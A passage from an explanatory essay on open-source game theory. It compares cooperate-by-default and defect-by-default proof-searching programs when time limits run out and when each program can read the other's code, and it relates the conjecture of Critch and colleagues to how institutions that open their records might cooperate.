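The agent from the LessWrong post doesn't have this problem if it has enough time. It can prove that taking the $10 yields at least $10, and a proof that it yields at least $0 doesn't lower that bound. So to judge a time limit, we need to know what the agent searches for and how it uses the proofs it finds.

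### How others respond to a default

A timeout rule is part of an agent's policy, and others who can read the agent's code can plan for what it will do when time runs out, so a designer can't treat the rule as a neutral placeholder. Critch and colleagues note that an agent still takes some action if it has thought about a question without reaching a conclusion, even if only to delay further.

An opponent can exploit the cooperate-by-default program by making its own code hard to analyse. If the opponent defects but no proof of this fits within k characters, the program cooperates and gets 0 while the opponent gets 3. The defect-by-default program instead gives cooperative opponents a reason to make their code easy to analyse, because it defects unless it finds a proof within k characters that they cooperate.

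Critch and colleagues have not worked out what happens when the two programs meet, despite having the full code of both. They conjecture that the defect-by-default program defects and the other cooperates, as they would if both searches reached their limits without finding a proof. To prove this, they would need to show that each search fails even though each program can reason about the other's search.

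Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions may face similar problems. Two companies may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they open their records to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and then defect itself. Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions about to reveal their inner workings first consider a policy of cooperating only once they know the other side will cooperate. The theorem shows that a cautious default can lead to more cooperation than a generous one when the other side can see it. It doesn't prove that the policy would work for institutions, because people and companies don't reason by searching for formal proofs.
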